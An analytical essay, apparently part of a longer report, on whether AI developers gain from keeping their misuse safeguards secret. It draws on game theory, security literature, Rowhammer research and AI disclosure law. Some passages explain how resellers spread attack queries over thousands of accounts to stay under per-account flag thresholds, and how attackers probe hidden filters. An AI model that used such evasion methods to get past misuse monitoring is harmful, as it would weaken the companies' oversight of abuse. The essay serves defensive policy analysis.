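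In these programmes, a login works like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense because it is small and the company can cancel it at once. Both companies try to make logins hard to steal and quick to expire. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to use login methods that resist phishing. Anthropic limits API keys for Defense Access to seven days and will stop allowing them on December 15, 2026. In its own developer console, it already requires customers in the two higher tiers to turn API keys off.

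An identity check on an applicant doesn't show who uses the account later. If someone steals a vetted user's login, the company has to notice the misuse and close the account. Anthropic normally keeps vetted users' data so that it can look for misuse, but some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme without having their data kept. OpenAI has similar concerns about uses it can't see. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company may restrict its permissive models where it stores no data, particularly on other companies' platforms.

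Anthropic also restricts what vetted customers can pass on. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. It can then deliver finished work or, if it has Defense Access, offer a product in which clients neither direct the model nor see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

Illegal resellers ignore such rules. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with AI models accessed through illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Many of these attacks would not have needed a vetted account. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in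 AI-driven attacks* describes tools that tried easily guessed passwords and exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC said the attackers were not using new vulnerabilities.

Resale does the most damage to defences that count flags per account. Anthropic found one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In the earlier example, an attack with 660,000 queries triggered 66,000 flags. Spread over 20,000 accounts, that would be about three flags each, fewer than the five that a typical customer would trigger in 10,000 exchanges. Three flags in the attacker's 33 queries per account would still be a high rate, but other customers' traffic could hide it. Closing accounts one by one would not help much, because the network replaces them.

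A network of that size could not operate inside a tier with 25 or 75 named users. Defense Access is more exposed because organisations have no default limit on users and individuals can join by passing an ID check. A stolen or shared Defense Access account would give an attacker more help than an ordinary account, but less than an account in a higher tier.

Attackers who can't get such an account have other options. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell jailbroken models, and that open models are approaching the hacking abilities of those from the leading companies. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has seen Russian groups retrain open models for their own purposes. Vetting therefore keeps from attackers only the abilities they can't find elsewhere. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*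 (June 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

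## What keeping a defence secret is worth

Suppose a company has two filters, A and B, and an attacker has two attacks. Attack 1 succeeds 10% of the time against A and 80% against B. Attack 2 succeeds 80% of the time against A and 10% against B. If the company always uses A and the attacker knows this, the attacker uses attack 2 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the company hides its choice, the attacker has to guess and succeeds 45% of the time on average. Secrecy therefore lowers the attacker's success rate on a single attempt by 35 percentage points.

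A second attempt removes much of that advantage. An attacker who tries each attack once fails only if both fail, which happens 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time, so the success rate is 82%. If attack 1 fails, the attacker also learns that the company is probably using filter A, with odds of nine to two.

The company could instead draw a filter at random for every query, with equal odds, and publish those odds. Either attack then succeeds 45% of the time. An attacker who tries both succeeds 70% of the time (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70), because each draw is independent of the last. The table assumes that the attacker chooses the best attacks available and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

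| The company's choice | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, which the attacker knows | 80% | 96% |
| One filter, which the attacker has to guess | 45% | 82% |
| A new draw for each query, with published odds | 45% | 70% |

The random draw does at least as well as the hidden filter and has no secret design that could leak. But after ten attempts the attacker is almost certain to have succeeded in all three cases. If the company ran both filters on every request, and they failed independently, each attempt would succeed only 8% of the time, whatever the attacker knew. Running both would take more computation and block more customers.

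### Why publishing the odds costs nothing

The random draw is an example of the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let aᵢⱼ be the success rate of attack i against filter j. The attacker chooses attack i with probability pᵢ, and the company chooses filter j with probability qⱼ. Then

max over p of min over q of Σ pᵢ qⱼ aᵢⱼ = min over q of max over p of Σ pᵢ qⱼ aᵢⱼ

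The left side is the best average the attacker can guarantee by choosing its odds first and letting the company respond. On the right, the company chooses its odds first and the attacker responds. Since the two are equal, a company that has chosen the best odds loses nothing by announcing them.

In the example, if the company uses filter A with probability q, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.7q and attack 2 with probability 0.1 + 0.7q. The attacker's best success rate is lowest when q is 0.5, where both attacks succeed 45% of the time. If the company used filter A 70% of the time, an attacker who knew this would choose attack 2 and succeed 59% of the time. The company only has to keep the individual draws secret, and a fresh random draw passes both tests for a legitimate secret.

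The theorem assumes two players with a limited number of options, where one player's gain is the other's loss and only the average result matters. A real company also cares about the customers its filters block, so its losses are not simply the attacker's gains. To calculate the best odds, it has to know every attack and how well each one works, which is rarely possible. If the attacker invents a third attack that succeeds 80% of the time against both filters, choosing between them at random doesn't help against it. Carlini and Wagner used this approach against MagNet, finding pictures that worked against many copies at once.

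### How much attackers gain from knowing that a defence exists

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, built a similar game from measurements on image classifiers. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and one defended against adversarial examples. The attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate model, which can also be ordinary or defended. The attacker has neither the target's weights nor query access, and so has a harder task than a gray-box attacker.

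The researchers ran nine attacks on 181 models, 89 of which had a defence. The table shows the target's average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Target | Surrogate | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 71.4 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary | Defended | 19.3 | 7.1 |
| Defended | Ordinary | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | 8.1 | 4.0 |

Attacks do more damage when the surrogate matches the target, even if the two have different defences. But Fenaux and colleagues calculated that an attacker gains very little by knowing in advance which kind of model the defender uses. Averaged over the nine attacks, the gain was 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. An attacker who could also pick the best of the nine gained nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

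The gain from secrecy is small because the defender's choice is easy to guess. On CIFAR-10, the defended models made fewer errors under attack on average than the ordinary ones, whichever surrogate the attacker used. A sensible attacker would therefore expect the defender to use a defended model.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from hiding whether a model is defended, but their figures support this only weakly. They also compare a hidden choice with a public commitment to a single kind of model, so a defender who published the odds and drew a model at random would lose nothing by being open. They suggest combining different defences. Their more useful finding may be for evaluators: letting the attacker use defended surrogates made the best attack 3.73 times as damaging on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as damaging on ImageNet.

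### Attackers with limited skill

These games assume that the attacker already has a list of working attacks. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, questions a related assumption behind Kerckhoffs's principle, that the attacker will find any practical way to break a system. Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. Later cryptographers assumed a realistic amount, but they still put no limit on the attacker's ingenuity. Real attackers' ingenuity is limited, and Pavlovic argues that defenders could exploit this.

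Cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In 2011, Pavlovic hoped for programs whose workings would be similarly hard to recover, but he did not yet have a method for producing them. The argument is also weaker now that attackers can cheaply use AI models to supply ingenuity. GPT-4 wrote all the code for Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian in 2023, and AI agents have since become much better at finding attacks on their own.

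Pavlovic points out that standard definitions of security let attackers probe the system but not the reverse. The paper illustrates this with two players who push against each other's borders with equal force. Each player can see the opponent's next move only in the area their own territory encloses, so a defender who holds a compact circle learns about an attack when the border moves.

An attacker outside a system needs to find only one way in, while the defender has to guard them all. Once the attacker is inside, the advantage shifts to the defender, who needs only one telltale sign to recognise an attacker trying to hide them all. An attacker with an account on an AI service is already inside in this sense. By this argument, a company has more reason to hide how it recognises suspicious accounts than how its filters work.

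### What secrecy gains and what it costs

Liu and colleagues tested their detector, DAFAR, mainly against an attacker unaware of it. They argued that, in practice, confidentiality and the way companies package software make it difficult for attackers to learn everything about a model and its defences.

Most attackers probably do not know the details of the defence. Few people who try to jailbreak a chatbot have seen the code of its filters. But an attacker who lacks some details can still suspect a detector and prepare for one, as the partly informed attackers did against the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied. One skilled attacker can also pass a finished attack on to many people who know nothing about the defence.

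A better argument for secrecy is that it slows attackers down. When Cornelius and colleagues attacked SHIELD, a cropping step they didn't know about stopped them until they looked into it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) criticise secrecy in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they accept that if an owner installs the best protection available and doesn't describe it, attackers may find weaknesses more slowly because they first have to work out how the system operates.

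How much the delay matters depends on how often the defender replaces the defence. Suppose an attacker needs two weeks to break a filter if its design is public and five weeks if it is secret. If the company replaces the filter every four weeks, and each replacement forces the attacker to start again, secrecy prevents an attack that would otherwise work for two weeks out of every four. If the company replaces the filter only every 26 weeks, secrecy reduces the period of exposure from 24 weeks to 21. The extra queries an attacker needs may also help the company notice the attack.

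Defenders of secrecy can add that they don't rely on it alone. Hall and colleagues accept that Kerckhoffs's principle allows this, but object that secrecy tends to weaken the other measures. A company that sees few successful attacks can't easily tell whether its filter is strong or whether attackers haven't worked it out yet. In the two-filter game, the company with the hidden filter would see 45% of single attempts succeed, with little warning that a leak would raise this to 80%.

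Secrecy also makes the company's claims harder to check. If the company announces that a filter stops 99% of attacks, customers can't judge the figure without knowing what the attackers knew. Hall and colleagues recommend that developers publish a threat model stating which attacks a system protects against and which it doesn't. They consider this especially important where AI affects people who can't opt out, for instance in policing or decisions about welfare payments.

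Finally, keeping a defence secret means that fewer people look for faults in it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs public competitions for new cryptographic methods, in which entrants must publish a full description of their method and anyone can try to break it. Companies then use the tested methods inside products whose wider design they keep secret. A developer of AI safeguards could similarly publish the design of a filter for others to attack while keeping its own settings private. Hall and colleagues report that such testing is currently harder in AI. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage it, and some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings before publication.

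*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* relies mostly on historical evidence and does not measure how much safer openness has made any particular system. It also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the faults quickly. A company that published its filter's design but ignored reports of flaws would help only attackers.

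### Anderson's case that open and closed systems can be equally secure

Openness helps both attackers and defenders find faults. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, set out conditions under which these two effects cancel exactly. He first presented the argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and explained it further in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

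The argument uses a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Testers find the most obvious faults first, and each later fault takes longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which the software fails is roughly

E ≈ K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. After 10,000 hours of testing, for example, a program might fail about once in every 10,000 hours.

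Now suppose that hiding the code makes every fault λ times harder to find. If only attackers are affected, the rate at which they find faults falls to K / (λt). But if testers can't see the code either, t hours of their work achieve only as much as t / λ hours did before. The rate is then

K / (λ · t / λ) = K / t

which is the same as for the open system. If λ is 5, the testers do the equivalent of only 2,000 hours of open testing. An attacker who could see the code would find a fault in about 2,000 hours, but an attacker who can't see it takes 10,000.

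Anderson argues that a company gains less than it might expect from hiding its code from attackers while letting its own staff see it, because outsiders usually do most of the testing. A large software company may have dozens of paid testers with the source code and tens of thousands of volunteers without it, so the volunteers' work soon outweighs the staff's. The same reasoning suggests that hiding a filter is more valuable to an AI company whose own staff find most of its weaknesses than to one that depends on outsiders.

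The proof assumes that a system has many independent faults, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. Anderson discusses several ways real systems differ. For instance, paid evaluators are often much less effective than hostile ones, and companies sometimes delay repairs to protect their reputation.

Secrecy can be especially misleading when a system's faults are related, because finding one can help people find others. The processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for about 20 years with no known attacks, mainly because few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to their rather obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

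Another of Anderson's examples probably describes AI filters better than the ideal case does. In it, a system has a million faults, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker finds one of them after about 1,000 hours. A defender who has spent a million hours on testing has only about one chance in a thousand of having found that same fault. A filter on a language model has to handle a practically unlimited number of possible prompts, so fixing the known failures may leave many others, whether the defence is public or secret.

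### Swire's account of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) examines why military planners value secrecy while computer security experts distrust it. Its main example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first intruder, but anyone who sees that intruder fall in will walk around it. Secrecy is therefore most useful when an attacker gets only one attempt, learns little from it, and can't tell anyone else.

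Attacks on computers often take little effort and happen frequently. The US military once reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems. Suppose there are twelve ways to break into a program and the designer has set traps on eleven of them. An attacker with one copy of the program runs a serious risk of hitting a trap, but an attacker with many copies can try each way in turn and publish the one that works.

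Swire suggests that a defender can move the pits between attacks, so that each attack is like the first. Drawing a new filter for every query serves the same purpose. Hidden cameras are another exception, because an intruder can walk past one many times without learning that it is there. On an AI service, a filter is like the pit, since an attacker learns something about it from every refusal. Monitoring that analyses conversations afterwards is more like the camera, at least until the company closes an account, so it is a better candidate for secrecy than the filter.

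*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain | Open source |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate organisations have to install a fix and the trustworthy ones can't be informed without informing the rest. It helps least when a single organisation knows who its defenders are and can order them to act.

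By this test, a guardrail that thousands of developers download belongs with open source, because its users need to hear about faults before they can protect themselves. A filter that one company runs on its own service is closer to the military case, because the company can repair it without its customers installing anything.

A company can reasonably publish a general description of its filter and withhold the exact parameters. The description can help outside researchers considerably while giving attackers little they couldn't have guessed, but the parameters would let attackers prepare an attack without sending a query or triggering a flag.

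### AI agents and hidden Rowhammer defences

The most direct recent test of secrecy comes from computer memory. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory can change stored bits in neighbouring rows. An attacker can use this to corrupt data or gain access to it. Memory manufacturers have built in defences and often kept the designs of those defences secret.

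*AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* (Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured what this secrecy was worth. The researchers took seven defences and deliberately gave them too little capacity to be secure. They asked AI agents to find memory access patterns that flipped bits, triggered as many protective operations as possible, or stalled the memory controller for as long as possible. Some agents had full information about the defence, while others had partial information or none.

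The agents achieved these goals no matter how much the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should not count a secret design as a layer of defence. Because all seven defences were weak by design, the study mainly shows that secrecy doesn't make a weak defence effective. It is less informative about how much longer a nearly adequate defence would last if its design were hidden.

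Attacks on real products suggest that secrecy does not protect stronger defences for long either. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) describes how two earlier programs, TRRespass and Blacksmith, defeated hidden defences inside memory chips by trying one access pattern after another until something worked. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) later reverse engineered the more advanced defences in DDR5, a newer generation of memory. The better design made attacks harder, because it had far fewer blind spots and an effective attack had to track thousands of refresh operations.

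Hidden defences for AI models share some of this weakness. Attackers can easily make many attempts, observe the results and leave much of the work to AI agents. But in Nasr and colleagues' tests of MELON, the search succeeded less often when the attacker didn't know the design.

Secrecy might last longer for an AI service than for a memory chip. Anyone can buy a chip and test it for months, while a service can limit queries and close accounts. The company can also retrain a filter after an attack, whereas a manufacturer can't easily change a defence built into chips it has already sold. Someone attacking a chip can also see clearly that the attack worked, because a bit has changed, while someone attacking a language model may have to judge whether an answer is accurate enough to be useful. None of these differences helps much if the attacker can download the same guardrail and study it privately.

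Hardware engineers have less need for secrecy than AI companies do. *From Fleet to Lab* examines Sigries, a Rowhammer defence already in use, and proposes an alternative called FiRM. Both are designed for an attacker who knows the algorithm and its parameters. One version of FiRM has a deterministic security guarantee and needs less than two-thirds of the storage that Sigries does. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a filter that judges whether text is harmful. AI companies therefore have more reason to want the extra time that secrecy may provide, but they also have more to lose if they mistake secrecy for a strong defence.

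Early experience with disguised software suggests something similar. In *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, the security company Quarkslab gave AI agents a series of increasingly disguised programs and asked them to recover hidden text. A customer had claimed that AI had made such disguises pointless. Quarkslab thought this was not right but "not entirely wrong either".

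### What the law lets developers withhold

Large AI developers already publish a good deal about their safeguards. Anthropic describes its classifiers and OpenAI gives examples of what each access tier allows, but an attacker can't get a copy of the filter from either.

California now requires some disclosure under Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's main publication duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

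The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risks, including how they apply safeguards and use outside experts to test whether the safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

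The required descriptions are general, so a company can comply without explaining how a particular filter works. It can also redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. The company must keep the unredacted version for five years, but AGORA's copy of the law contains no general duty to send that version to the state.

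A company must report a newly discovered jailbreak as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to serious consequences, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. Companies can therefore repair most weaknesses without telling the public about them.

The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure to a regulator. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and of any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. EU confidentiality rules protect what they send.

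Even the unredacted framework describes the company's processes and safeguards only at a high level, so the AI Office does not automatically receive the exact design of every filter.

Under the EU's approach, at least one outsider sees the unredacted framework, which partly addresses the complaint that outsiders can't check a company's claims. It does less to add people looking for faults. In California, the main check on a published claim is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law does not require a company to say whether the people who tested a safeguard knew how it worked.
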